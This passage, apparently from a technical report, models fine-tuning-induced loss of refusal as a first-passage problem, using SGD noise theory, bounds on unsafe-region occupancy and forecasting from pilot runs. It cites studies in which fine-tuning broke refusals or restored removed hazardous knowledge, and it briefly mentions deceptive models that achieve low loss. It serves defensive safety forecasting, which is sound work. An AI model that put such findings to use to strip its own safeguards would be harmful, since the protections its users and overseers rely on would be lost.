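Many training recipes shorten extreme steps, a practice called gradient clipping. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, analysed what happens when no step can be longer than $b$. If the nearest edge of the valley is at distance $r$, the run needs at least $J = \lceil r/b\rceil$ large jumps, where the brackets mean rounding up. The wait is then roughly proportional to

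$$\eta^{-(1 + J(\alpha-1))}.$$

One large jump arrives about every $\eta^{-\alpha}$ steps. The drift takes about $1/\eta$ steps to pull the weights back, and the chance of another large jump in that window is about $\eta^{\alpha-1}$. Each additional jump needed therefore multiplies the wait by $\eta^{-(\alpha-1)}$, which gives the exponent. With $\alpha = 1.2$, cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the wait about 16 times as long if one jump is enough, 25 times if two are needed and 40 times if three are needed.

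Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, prove that in a landscape with many valleys, clipped runs with small learning rates spend almost all their time in the widest ones. Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, allow the noise distribution to change with the weights, which is more realistic for SGD, and derive where the run leaves the valley. In several dimensions, the number of jumps needed to leave depends on both the distance to the edge and how the drift moves the weights between jumps.

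In all these heavy-tailed results, the scaled exit time again becomes exponentially distributed, so a tester can't tell Gaussian from heavy-tailed noise by looking at a histogram of failure times. The tester would have to change the learning rate and see whether the average failure time changes exponentially or as a power law.

These theorems apply less directly to language models than their mention of clipping suggests, because they keep the maximum step $b$ fixed as the learning rate shrinks. Another common method is to clip the gradient before multiplying it by the learning rate. The longest possible step then shrinks too, and the number of jumps needed grows without limit.

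Adam has a similar effect because a very large gradient enters both the numerator and the denominator of the update. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, one such gradient moves a weight by at most about 3.2 learning rates in that step, and by about 32 in total as the running average fades. Heavy-tailed gradients therefore need not produce heavy-tailed steps.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

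In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured gradient noise during LoRA fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B on science questions and a related vision model on medical images, each for 5,000 steps with a batch size of 4. At five checkpoints, they computed the distance between each small batch's gradient and the gradient on the full training set. Histograms of these distances resembled samples from a fitted heavy-tailed distribution. The distances also tended to be larger at weights farther from the end of the run.

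The fits are hard to take literally. At the first three checkpoints of the language model, the fitted parameter was 0.2, the lowest value the search allowed. This implies a tail index of 0.4 for the size of the error, and so an infinite average, but Sahin and colleagues' theory assumes a finite one. By the last checkpoint, the implied index had risen to about 1.7. Noise that resembles the fitted curve could also come from a distribution with lighter tails. If the noise has finite variance, larger batches would bring it closer to Gaussian.

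Evidence for heavy-tailed noise in models trained from scratch is mixed. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports tail indices near 2, the Gaussian value, for the attention matrices of a 287-million-weight language model, but between about 1.18 and 1.27 for one group of matrices in its other layers. These estimates pool many weights, and pooled noise can look heavy-tailed even if each weight's noise is Gaussian, because the variances differ between weights. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) partly avoids this problem by plotting randomly chosen weights separately in a small GPT-style model, and also finds heavier-than-Gaussian tails.

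These measurements don't settle whether extreme batches could break refusal, because the studies measured raw gradients. A first-passage model depends on the tail of the distribution of actual updates along the safety coordinate, after clipping and Adam's rescaling.

### Oberman's bounds on being in an unsafe region

Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, studies the probability that the weights are in an unsafe region $U$ at a given time. This is an occupancy probability, not a first-passage probability. The work supports a safety case for Scientist AI, a proposed system that makes predictions without acting as an agent. It models training as

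$$dQ_t = -\nabla J(Q_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t ,$$

where $Q_t$ is the vector of $d$ weights, $J$ is the training loss and the noise is equally strong in all directions.

Most of the results assume that the curvature of the loss lies between two positive constants, $m$ and $L$, in every direction and at every point. The loss then has a single minimum, where Oberman sets its value to zero and assumes the model is safe. This assumption describes a late stage of training or a fine-tuning run within one valley. A second assumption, the energy gap, requires every point in $U$ to have a loss of at least $G > 0$.

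After a long time, the weights settle into an equilibrium distribution with density proportional to $e^{-2J/\sigma^2}$. Let $p_\infty$ be the equilibrium probability of being in $U$. For weak noise, Oberman proves that

$$p_\infty \le \exp\!\left[-\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2G}{L}} - \sqrt{\frac{d\sigma^2}{2m}}\right)^{2}\,\right],$$

provided that the first square root is larger than the second. The first is the shortest distance from the minimum at which the loss can reach $G$. The second is an upper limit on how far noise keeps the weights from the minimum on average. If $m = L$, the condition says that $G$ must exceed $d\sigma^2/4$, which is exactly the average loss that the noise adds at equilibrium. The required gap therefore grows with the number of weights.

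A second bound, for strong noise, has the form $Ke^{-Ad/2}$ with $A = \log(\pi\sigma^2/L)$, and it applies when $A$ is positive. The exponential factor suggests that unsafe regions are exponentially unlikely in large models, but Oberman warns that any growth of $K$ with dimension must be counted against it. $K$ depends on the volume of $U$, which changes with the units used for the weights. Using units ten times smaller raises $A$ by $\log 100$ and multiplies that volume by $10^d$, so the two changes cancel.

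The finite-time bound is

$$P(Q_t \in U) \le p_\infty\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\chi_0^2}{p_\infty}}\;e^{-mt}\right).$$

Here $\chi_0^2$ measures how different the starting distribution is from equilibrium. The proof divides the density at time $t$ by the equilibrium density. The typical difference between this ratio and 1 shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the extra probability in $U$.

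The bound falls to $2p_\infty$ after a burn-in time of

$$t_b = \frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{\chi_0^2}{p_\infty}.$$

Before then, it can exceed 1, in which case it guarantees nothing. A rarer unsafe region has a longer burn-in. If $p_\infty$ shrinks exponentially with $d$, the burn-in grows in proportion to $d$.

Oberman gives two ways to control the burn-in. First, if the starting density is never more than $M$ times the equilibrium density, occupancy never exceeds $Mp_\infty$. Second, some regions approach equilibrium faster than the general rate $m$, which shortens the burn-in. For a quadratic loss, a ball far from the minimum approaches equilibrium at nearly twice that rate for a long time, while a slice of the shell where most of the equilibrium probability lies approaches it no faster than $m$.

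Fine-tuning starts from one known set of weights, which makes both $M$ and $\chi_0^2$ infinite. A forecaster can measure time from slightly later, after noise has spread out the distribution, but $\chi_0^2$ may still be very large.

The finite-time bound also holds for some non-convex losses with several valleys if a slower rate replaces $m$. When a high barrier separates the valleys, however, that rate is exponentially small, so the burn-in becomes as long as the waits that Kramers' formula describes. Oberman also extends the bound to discrete steps with added Gaussian noise, but not to the uneven noise of SGD.

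### Passing through an unsafe region

Oberman's main example has one weight, the loss $J(Q) = Q^2/2$ and $\sigma^2 = 2$. The weight starts at 10, and the unsafe region is the interval from 4 to 6. At time $t$, it is normally distributed with mean $10e^{-t}$ and variance $1 - e^{-2t}$.

At $t = \log 2$, or about 0.69, the mean is 5 and the variance is 3/4. The edges of the interval are each 1.155 standard deviations from the mean, so the occupancy is

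$$2\,\Phi(1.155) - 1 \approx 0.75 .$$

At equilibrium, the weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the occupancy is only 0.00003, or about 3 in 100,000.

The share of runs that have ever entered the interval is different. A continuous path from 10 can't get below 6 without touching the interval, so that share is at least the probability of being below 6:

| Time | Mean weight | Inside the interval now | Have entered it at least once |
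|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 46% | at least 47% |
| 0.69 | 5.0 | 75% | at least 88% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 36% | at least 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.5% | at least 99.99% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4% | over 99.99% |
| Long run | 0 | 0.003% | 100% |

Every run eventually reaches values near zero and so enters the interval. The first-passage probability is therefore 1, although occupancy never rises much above three quarters and ends near zero.

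The energy gap did not prevent this. The loss is at least 8 everywhere in the interval but 50 at the starting point, so the unsafe region lies on the downhill path to the minimum. Fine-tuning can likewise pass through unsafe weights even when an energy gap keeps the final weights safe, because the loss on the customer's data is usually highest at the start.

The bounds are also conservative in this example. At equilibrium, the weak-noise bound gives 0.011, about 350 times the true value. If the clock restarts at $\log 2$, the finite-time bound guarantees an occupancy below $2p_\infty$ only from about time 16, whereas the actual occupancy is below that level by about time 4.

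Occupancy and first passage still differ when runs start at the minimum. The unsafe interval begins four standard deviations from the minimum at 0, so the earlier slope calculation gives an average wait of about 2,000 time units. After 10,000 units, more than 99% of runs have visited the interval at least once, but the chance that a given run is there at a given moment is still about 3 in 100,000. Those visits matter if a company may deploy any checkpoint, or saves the model as soon as its task score peaks.

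### Does losing refusal raise the fine-tuning loss?

A run faces a barrier if the loss must rise on the way to failure, and an energy gap if the failed weights have a higher loss than the minimum. Wang and Zhu study a barrier without a gap. Crossing between their two zero-loss valleys takes exponentially long, but because the valleys have equal loss, nothing drives a run back quickly once it has crossed. Oberman's interval has a gap but no barrier on its far side, so a run that enters it soon leaves.

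Oberman calls the energy gap "a hypothesis, not a theorem". The hypothesis fails by definition if unsafe weights have the same loss as safe ones, as with a deceptive model that achieves a low loss. Lost refusal could be a simpler case, because if the customer's data contain no harmful requests, a model that has stopped refusing them can fit the data as well as one that still refuses.

A model with two weights illustrates this. Let the average loss be $x^2/2$, and let refusal depend only on $y$. Individual examples may still push $y$ either way, but on average nothing pulls it back. It moves like Redner's unbiased walker, so it is certain to reach the boundary eventually. The curvature along $y$ is zero, so Oberman's convexity assumption fails too. If the loss instead slopes slightly downhill along $y$, the run fails by ordinary drift. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*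 (2026) makes the general point that exponentially long escapes require a barrier, and that a path along which the loss never rises removes this kind of trap.

Weight decay provides a small restoring force. In LoRA, it shrinks the two added matrices, which pulls the model back toward its original weights. But with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, it shrinks them by only one part in a million per step, which is negligible over a few hundred steps.

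Existing fine-tuning results mostly look like drift. Qi, Zeng and colleagues broke Llama-2's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, with no gradient noise to carry the model over a barrier, though these harmful examples pushed directly against refusal. For ordinary data, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found steady movement along their danger directions, which also suggests a slope rather than a long wait followed by a sudden escape.

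Refusals in the training data make a gap more plausible. Suppose 5% of the examples are refusals and the model's probability of giving them falls from nearly 1 to one half. The average loss then rises by about $0.05 \times \log 2 \approx 0.035$, unless the change also improves the fit to the other examples. But this gap protects refusal only for the kinds of request that the training refusals represent, because a model could keep refusing those and start answering others without raising the training loss.

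A tester could check for a gap by comparing the fine-tuning loss of models that have lost refusal with that of equally well-trained models that have kept it. To look for a barrier, the tester could measure the loss along paths between the two sets of weights. A path with no rise in loss would prove that no barrier separates them, but a rise along the straight line would be inconclusive, because a curved path might avoid it. The tester could also continue training the failed models on the same customer data with several seeds. If refusal does not return, the training is not pulling the model back to the safe side.

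## Forecasting the failure step from pilot runs

To forecast when a planned fine-tuning job will break refusal, a developer needs to know the distance from the original model to the boundary, and the drift and noise of the safety coordinate. The developer can estimate all three from pilot runs, which are trial runs of the same recipe with different seeds. Pilot runs are practical if refusal fails early in a long job, since ten 200-step pilots take as much training as one 2,000-step job.

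The methods come from engineering and medical statistics. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews decades of models in which a failure or other event occurs when a random process first reaches a boundary. In one model, the process is the distance between the positions of management and labour during a strike, which ends when that distance reaches zero.

For fine-tuning, the procedure would be:

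1. Fix the test prompts, the judge, the safety threshold and the crossing rule.
2. Run several seeds, and record the safety coordinate and the refusal rate at every check.
3. Estimate the drift and noise from the changes in the coordinate.
4. Fit the link function, which turns the safety threshold into a boundary on the coordinate.
5. Choose a crossing-time model and calculate the distribution of failure steps.
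6. Test the forecast on runs that played no part in the first five steps.

### Designing the pilot runs

The pilots should vary only what will vary in the real job. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a new seed by default changes the training examples, the test prompts, the initial LoRA weights and the batch order. This helps test whether a result holds in general, but a customer with a fixed dataset wants to know how much the failure step varies on that dataset. Pilots that also changed the examples would probably overstate that variation. Changing the test prompts between seeds would make measurement error look like a difference between runs.

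Pilots should also continue well past the threshold. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues reported their main results at step 300 but extended some runs to 1,000 steps to see whether the damage lasted. A long run shows whether the drift is steady, and it avoids a bias that comes from ending the data at the crossing.

In *Estimation in discretely observed diffusions killed at a threshold*, Bibbona and Ditlevsen (2010) studied this bias because a neuron's voltage record ends when the voltage reaches a threshold and the neuron fires. They simulated 10,000 paths with a drift of 0.1, a noise level of 1.5 and a boundary at 10, and estimated the drift from each path separately. The estimates averaged 0.32, more than three times the true drift.

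A simple calculation explains most of this. If a run covers the distance $a$ in $T$ steps, the natural estimate of its drift is $a/T$. For a process with steady drift $\mu$ and noise $\sigma$, the average of that estimate is

$$E\!\left[\frac{a}{T}\right] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{a},$$

because very fast runs raise the average of $1/T$ a lot. With Bibbona and Ditlevsen's numbers, this gives 0.325. Dividing the total distance covered by all runs by their total number of steps reduces the bias roughly in proportion to the number of runs. Fine-tuning, unlike a neuron's record, doesn't have to end at the crossing, so a tester can avoid the problem by letting every pilot run for the same number of steps.

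In *Safety for Whom?*, two seeds of the same recipe differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in harmful answers, but by up to 8 points in refusals of harmless prompts. If failure were defined to include over-refusal, forecasting it would probably take more pilot runs.

### Separating three kinds of variation

Two pilot runs can have different coordinates at the same step because of gradient noise, different drifts, or measurement error. A forecast has to treat these separately because gradient noise and different drifts spread out the actual failure steps, while measurement error only makes those steps harder to determine.

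Chen and Li (2026), in *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis*, use a model of gradual wear that contains all three. Adapted to fine-tuning, the measured coordinate of a run at step $t$ is

$$Y(t) = Mt + \sigma W_t + e_t .$$

The drift $M$ differs between runs, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. $W_t$ is Brownian motion, and $e_t$ is an independent measurement error with variance $v$. Chen and Li also let the starting value vary, which matters for machines but not for runs that all start from the same model. The covariance between measurements at steps $s$ and $t$ of one run is

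$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(Y(s), Y(t)\big) = \tau^2 st + \sigma^2\min(s,t) + v\,\mathbf 1[s=t],$$

where the last term applies only if $s = t$. The variance from drift differences grows with the square of the step, the variance from gradient noise grows in proportion to it, and measurement error stays constant. If all the quantities are normally distributed, these formulas determine the likelihood of the whole set of measurements, and software can search for the values of $\mu$, $\tau$, $\sigma$ and $v$ that maximize it. Chen and Li warn that such a search can get stuck at a local maximum, so it is worth starting it from several points.

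Here is an invented case with $\sigma = 0.15$, $\tau = 0.01$ and $v = 0.09$:

| Step | Variance from drift differences | Variance from gradient noise | Variance from measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 120 | 1.44 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 25.00 | 11.25 | 0.09 |

Short pilot runs provide almost no information about how drift differs between runs. If the average drift is 0.05, a $\tau$ of 0.01 is a 20% variation. A tester who measured each run's slope over 120 steps would see a standard deviation of 0.017, but gradient noise alone would produce 0.014. The tester would need about 65 runs for an 80% chance of telling these apart. If the runs last 500 steps and the drift stays steady throughout, about ten are enough.

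Measurement error can be estimated from changes between neighbouring checks. An error that makes one reading too high increases the change before it and decreases the change after it. With checks every $h$ steps, the change $D_j$ from one check to the next therefore has, within a run,

$$\operatorname{Var}(D_j) = \sigma^2h + 2v, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(D_j, D_{j+1}) = -v .$$

*Covariance Distributions in Single Particle Tracking* (2020) describes how physicists use the same relations, with extra terms for motion blur, when they film single particles under a microscope. The method still works if a few checks are missing. *Maximum likelihood estimates of diffusion coefficients from single-particle tracking experiments* (2020) notes that one can pool the changes from the segments on either side of a gap.

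In the invented case with $h = 10$, the variance of a change is 0.405 and the covariance is −0.09. Adding twice the covariance to the variance gives 0.225, and dividing by 10 gives the correct $\sigma^2$ of 0.0225. A tester who ignored measurement error would divide 0.405 by 10, get 0.0405, and overestimate the standard deviation of the failure step by about a third.

Momentum makes neighbouring changes more alike and can hide the negative covariance, so a safer way to estimate $v$ is to measure the same checkpoint several times. Fraser and colleagues did this for refusal and found more spread after fine-tuning than before, so late checkpoints should be among those measured repeatedly. A projection of the weights onto a fixed direction has no such measurement error, because the weights are known exactly.

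### From the coordinate to a boundary

Fitting the link function uses every checkpoint from every pilot. If the model answers $y_j$ of $n$ harmful prompts when the coordinate is $x_j$, the tester chooses the curve $g$ that maximizes

$$\sum_j \Big[y_j\log\big(1-g(x_j)\big) + (n-y_j)\log g(x_j)\Big].$$

Suppose the fitted curve is logistic with a steepness of 2 and a midpoint of 7.1. A 90% threshold puts the boundary at 6.0. If the midpoint is wrong by 0.25, the boundary is wrong by the same amount, and with a drift of 0.05 per step, the predicted average failure step is off by 5. Measurement error in the coordinate makes the fitted curve flatter than the true one, which also moves the boundary.

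The link function is valid only for the judge used to fit it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a search for refusal phrases and the safety classifier Llama Guard disagreed on 10.6% of answers (9,653 of 91,090), which is more than the 8-point fall from 98% to 90% refusal.

### A worked forecast

All the numbers here are invented. The pilots suggest that the original model is $a = 6$ units from the boundary, with a steady drift of $\mu = 0.05$ per step and noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ per square-root step. The crossing time then has the inverse Gaussian distribution derived earlier for steady drift, with

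$$E[T] = \frac{6}{0.05} = 120, \qquad \operatorname{SD}(T) = \sqrt{\frac{6\times 0.15^2}{0.05^3}} = \sqrt{1080} \approx 33 .$$

The 5% quantile is the step by which one run in twenty has crossed. The formula for the share of runs that have crossed gives 4.8% at step 74 and 5.3% at step 75, so the quantile is about 74. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 66, which is too early because the real distribution is skewed to the right. Half of all runs fail between about steps 96 and 139.

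Halving the learning rate under SGD halves both the drift per step and the noise per square-root step, to 0.025 and 0.075. The mean failure step doubles to 240, and the standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{2160} \approx 46$ steps. The 5% quantile rises to 172 steps, 2.3 times the original. It more than doubles because the standard deviation is now smaller relative to the mean.

Now return to the original learning rate and let the drift vary by 20% between runs. To a first approximation, this adds a standard deviation of 20% of 120, or 24 steps, and independent variances add:

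$$\operatorname{SD}(T) \approx \sqrt{1080 + 24^2} \approx 41 .$$

This somewhat understates the spread, because a decrease in drift delays failure more than an equal increase brings it forward. If half the runs have a drift of 0.04 and half have 0.06, the exact mean is 125 and the standard deviation is 45. The 5% quantile changes much less, from 74 to 70, because most of the extra variation is in late failures.

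The average drift is also uncertain. Ten pilot runs of 120 steps estimate it with a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{1200} \approx 0.0043$, even if all runs have the same drift. If the true drift were two standard errors higher, the 5% quantile would be 66 instead of 74, so a cautious developer would use 66.

Chen and Li allow the average path to be a straight line (steady drift), a power of time or an exponential curve. A tester can fit all three to the pilot runs and keep the one that best predicts the coordinate in a held-out run. Lee and Whitmore recommend looking for a "running time", a clock that makes the decline as regular as possible, as mileage might for car wear. In fine-tuning, the natural choice is the cumulative learning rate. But under SGD with a changing learning rate, drift accumulates with the sum of $\eta_i$ and noise variance with the sum of $\eta_i^2$, so the two need different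 clocks.

### Crossings between checks and runs that never cross

Sometimes a tester has only failure times, perhaps from old runs for which nobody saved the coordinate. Suppose run $i$ passed its check at step $l_i$ and failed the next one at $u_i$, and run $j$ had not failed when it ended at step $c_j$. If $F(t)$ is the share of runs that have crossed by step $t$, the likelihood of the data is

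$$L = \prod_i \big[F(u_i) - F(l_i)\big]\;\prod_j \big[1 - F(c_j)\big].$$

The second product accounts for the right-censored runs.

Suppose the first of three pilot runs crossed between steps 80 and 90, the second crossed between steps 100 and 110, and the third had not crossed by step 150. Under the worked forecast, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.091, 0.131 and 0.169. The likelihood is their product, about 0.0020. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make this likelihood as large as possible.

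Failure times alone can't determine $a$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately, because doubling all three leaves every probability unchanged. Lee and Whitmore therefore set $\sigma$ to 1. They also let the drift and the starting distance depend on known features of each case, which in fine-tuning could be the learning rate or the dataset. But they warn that effects on drift are hard to tell apart from effects on distance, since the average failure time depends only on the ratio of distance to drift. Recording the coordinate largely solves this problem.

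When the coordinate is available, a tester can also calculate the chance of a hidden crossing. If a process with steady drift is at $x$ at one check and at $y$ at the next, both below the boundary, the probability that it touched the boundary in between is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2(a-x)(a-y)}{\sigma^2h}\right).$$

The two readings already fix the average slope, so the drift does not appear. If both readings are 5.5 and the checks are ten steps apart, the probability is 11%. Bibbona and Ditlevsen include this term in their likelihood.

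### The delay from checking every ten steps

If a tester checks every 10 steps and a crossing is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, the next check comes an average of 5 steps after the crossing. But in about a quarter of runs in the worked example, the coordinate has crossed back by then, so the tester misses the crossing at that check.

The average total delay follows from how far past the boundary the coordinate is when a check first catches it. Let $r$ be the average of this overshoot. The drift carried the coordinate there, so the average observed failure step is $(a+r)/\mu$. Mannella (2026), in *Discrete-Time Exit Bias for Nonlinear Langevin Equations*, gives

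$$r \approx \sigma\sqrt h\left(0.5826 + \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\mu\sqrt h}{\sigma}\right).$$

The delay $r/\mu$ therefore has two parts,

$$\frac{0.5826\,\sigma\sqrt h}{\mu} + \frac h4 = 5.5 + 2.5 = 8.0 \text{ steps},$$

and the average observed crossing comes at step 128 instead of 120. The first part is the same as moving the boundary outward by $0.5826\,\sigma\sqrt h$. Mannella shows that the extra quarter of an interval also appears when the drift varies smoothly with position.

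The approximation assumes that the drift between checks is small compared with the noise. That doesn't really hold here, because the coordinate drifts 0.5 between checks and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.47. Even so, the exact series in *On Lerch's transcendent and the Gaussian random walk* (Janssen and van Leeuwaarden, 2007) gives a delay of 8.5 steps, so the simple correction still removes nearly all the error.

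Simulation is another way to check the formulas. Mannella compared the general formulas with simulations of up to 500 million paths and found the predicted corrections. For the worked example, the program only has to add normal random numbers with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.474 until the sum reaches 6, count them, and multiply the count by ten. With 100,000 runs, the standard error of the average is about 0.1 step, small enough to distinguish the exact answer of 128.5 from the approximate 128.0.

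More frequent checks shorten the delay in detecting a crossing, but they still don't catch every crossing on the first check. *On the Euler discretization error of Brownian motion about random times* (Dieker and Lagos, 2017) proves that the delay, counted in checking intervals, approaches a fixed distribution as the interval shrinks. In that limit, the first check after a crossing misses it half the time. These results assume exact readings. Measurement error can also cause false crossings before the real one.

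The delay also affects the likelihood for failure times, because the term $F(u_i) - F(l_i)$ is correct only if the crossing happened in the interval just before the failing check. In the worked example, this would make the estimated average about 3.5 steps too late.

### Simple rivals

A first-passage forecast is worth making only if it beats simpler methods that use the same pilots. The simplest method is to predict the pilots' median failure step. In the worked example, the inverse Gaussian median is about 116 steps, and the pilots' median should be close to that. For a new seed of the same recipe, both methods predict nearly the same step before the run starts, so the first-passage model has no real advantage as a point forecast.

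The first-passage model can improve on the pilot median once the new run is under way. At step 60, the average coordinate is 3, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A run that has reached 4 by then is 2 units from the failure threshold and should fail about 40 steps later, at step 100. A run that has reached only 2 should fail at about step 140. The forecast from the pilot median is step 116 for both runs.

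The second rival is a logistic curve fitted to refusal against training steps. If the coordinate moves steadily and the link function is logistic, this curve is identical to the first-passage model without noise. However, it can't forecast the failure well until refusal has started falling. In the worked example, the expected refusal rate is 99.97% at step 60 and 98.5% at step 100, so a curve fitted only to the new run would have almost no decline to extrapolate from until shortly before the failure.

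A nonparametric survival curve requires no assumption about drift or noise. For each interval between checks, the tester calculates the hazard, which is the number of runs that fail during the interval divided by the number still safe at its start. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) codes each machine with a 0 for every interval it survives and a 1 for the interval in which it fails, if it does. A machine still working at the end contributes only 0s, so it counts in every hazard up to that point.

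For the ten invented runs from the censoring example, the hazards in successive intervals are 3/10, 2/7, 1/5 and 0/4. Multiplying the chances of surviving each interval reproduces their survival curve. This method can describe a distribution of failure times of any shape, including one where some runs never fail. But with ten pilots, its estimate jumps by at least ten percentage points at each failure, so it has no useful 5% quantile. It also can't predict the effect of a new learning rate.

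The baseline forecasts should include obvious adjustments for differences between the pilot runs and the new run. Halving the learning rate probably doubles the failure step, roughly, so if the new run uses half the pilots' learning rate, the pilot median should be doubled before the comparison.

### Scoring forecasts on new runs

The test runs must be whole runs held out from fitting. Splitting one run's checkpoints between fitting and testing would make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model.

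Forecasts should be scored on both error and calibration. The error is the difference between the predicted median and the observed failure step. A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, for example if about 5% of new runs cross before the predicted 5% quantile. The logarithm of the forecast probability of the observed outcome covers both in a single score and also handles censored runs. In the worked example, that probability is 0.131 for a run that crossed between steps 100 and 110, and 0.169 for a censored run that ended safely at step 150.

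Checking early quantiles takes many runs. Suppose 15% of runs actually fail before the predicted 5% quantile. A test of 20 runs would still have a 65% chance of showing three or fewer early failures, which would not look unusual for a correct forecast. Lee and Whitmore suggest comparing the whole survival curve from the data with the fitted inverse Gaussian curve, separately for each group of cases. This uses more of the information, but the middle of the distribution dominates the comparison.

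Forecasts for new seeds, new learning rates and new datasets should be scored separately because they test different claims. New seeds test whether the fitted distribution describes the recipe. New learning rates test the predicted scaling, if the model is not refitted first. New datasets are much harder to forecast, since both the drift and the noise can change. A developer could estimate both from short runs on the new data, but in the worked example a single 20-step run measures the drift with a standard error of 0.034, which is two thirds of the drift. Ten such runs reduce the standard error to about a fifth of the drift.

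A forecast also needs a separate test on each new starting model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned versions of a Llama 3 model, Align-256 and Align-10k, on 100 Alpaca examples. Both started with an attack success rate of 0% but ended at 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively, so the initial refusal rate would not have been enough to transfer a forecast from one to the other.

### Choosing when to stop or check

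The simplest policy is to stop every job at an early quantile of the predicted failure step. In the worked example, stopping at step 74 limits the chance that a job has already crossed the threshold to 5%, and stopping at step 62 limits it to 1%. The right quantile depends on what the developer loses by training less. *Safety for Whom?* found that the extra training that increased harmful compliance could also reduce refusals of harmless prompts. It recommends choosing the stopping point from the measured curves.

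Developers can also use an early quantile to schedule checks. Only 0.7% of runs cross by step 60, so a developer who accepts that risk can skip expensive refusal tests until then and test often afterwards.

By monitoring the coordinate, the developer can train longer with less risk than by stopping every run at a fixed step. At each check, the developer can calculate the chance of crossing before the next one, using the remaining distance in place of $a$. With checks every ten steps, this chance reaches 5% when the coordinate is at about 4.6. If the developer stops each run at the first check above that level, runs last about 101 steps on average, and about 2% cross before they are stopped. Under the fixed rule, runs stop at step 74 and 5% cross. These figures hold only if the drift, noise and boundary are known exactly and the coordinate is measured without error. With realistic uncertainty,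 the developer would have to stop sooner.

### Why pilots can't establish very small risks

Suppose ten pilot runs all reach step 50 without losing their refusals. At 95% confidence, the true chance of failing by then could still be as high as 26%, because ten runs with that risk would all survive about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand would take 2,995 runs without a failure.

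A fitted formula can estimate how early the rarest failures occur, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail. The inverse Gaussian distribution in the worked example puts the 0.1% quantile at about step 51, and a small set of pilots is unlikely to contain a failure that early. A 20% variation in drift more than doubles the chance of crossing by step 51, and detecting that much variation reliably takes about 65 pilots of 120 steps each. A rare extreme batch could have a larger effect without showing up in any of the pilots.

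Extrapolating to rare events can be reasonable when there is more data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, then uses the largest of these probabilities to extrapolate to much larger numbers of queries. The method still assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment and reach far enough into the tail. A tester can add thousands of queries with fairly little effort, but each new observation of a failure step requires another training run.

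## Comparing predictions with measured degradation curves

No published study appears to have fitted a first-passage distribution to the steps at which refusal failed across many repeated runs. Li's exit-time experiments with image networks used the closest method, but they measured how long the weights took to leave a region, not how long refusal lasted. The evidence for each prediction therefore comes from experiments designed for other purposes. That evidence is fairly good for the effect of the learning rate, mixed for the shape of the curve, and very thin for the spread between runs.

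### The learning rate and the average failure step

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted training steps at five learning rates. Most of their counts are for relearning hazardous knowledge, not for refusal. They started from versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which other researchers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge, and stopped each run once the model scored above 60% on a multiple-choice test. Each count is an average over three seeds.

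If progress toward failure depends only on the sum of the learning rates so far, a higher rate should cause failure sooner. The table compares this prediction with the counts for TAR, one of the more resistant versions. Both sets of predictions start from the count at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

| Peak learning rate (millionths) | Measured steps | Predicted, constant rate | Predicted, actual schedule |
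|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reached by 510 | 633 | never |
| 5 | 126 | – | – |
| 8 | 76 | 79 | 86 |
| 10 | 66 | 63 | 74 |
| 30 | 66 | 21 | 40 |

Predicting that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the peak learning rate works well up to a rate of $10^{-5}$, but above that the prediction is off by a factor of three. The learning-rate schedule explains part of the error. The rate rose from zero to its peak over the first tenth of the run, then fell steadily back to zero. During a warm-up of $w$ steps with peak rate $\eta$, the rates add up to about $\eta n^2/2w$ after $n$ steps, so tripling the peak rate brings failure forward by a factor of only $\sqrt3$.

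The schedule also explains the result at the lowest learning rate, 1 millionth, where the model ended with a score of 31%. The learning rates over that whole run add up to 255 millionths, but the runs at 5 millionths needed a total of about 475 millionths to reach the target.

The count of 66 at the highest rate is still well above the predicted 40. Training diverged at higher rates, so the steps may have been too large for a continuous approximation. But chance could also explain the gap, because there were three seeds and their results differed a lot.

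A second experiment measured something closer to refusal. Rosati and colleagues trained the ordinary Llama model on harmful answers and stopped when a classifier flagged more than 60% of the model's answers to 64 harmful questions.

| Peak learning rate (millionths) | Measured steps | Predicted, constant rate | Predicted, actual schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 483 | 308 |
| 5 | 96 | – | – |
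| 8 | 76 | 60 | 76 |
| 10 | 63 | 48 | 68 |
| 30 | 40 | 16 | 39 |

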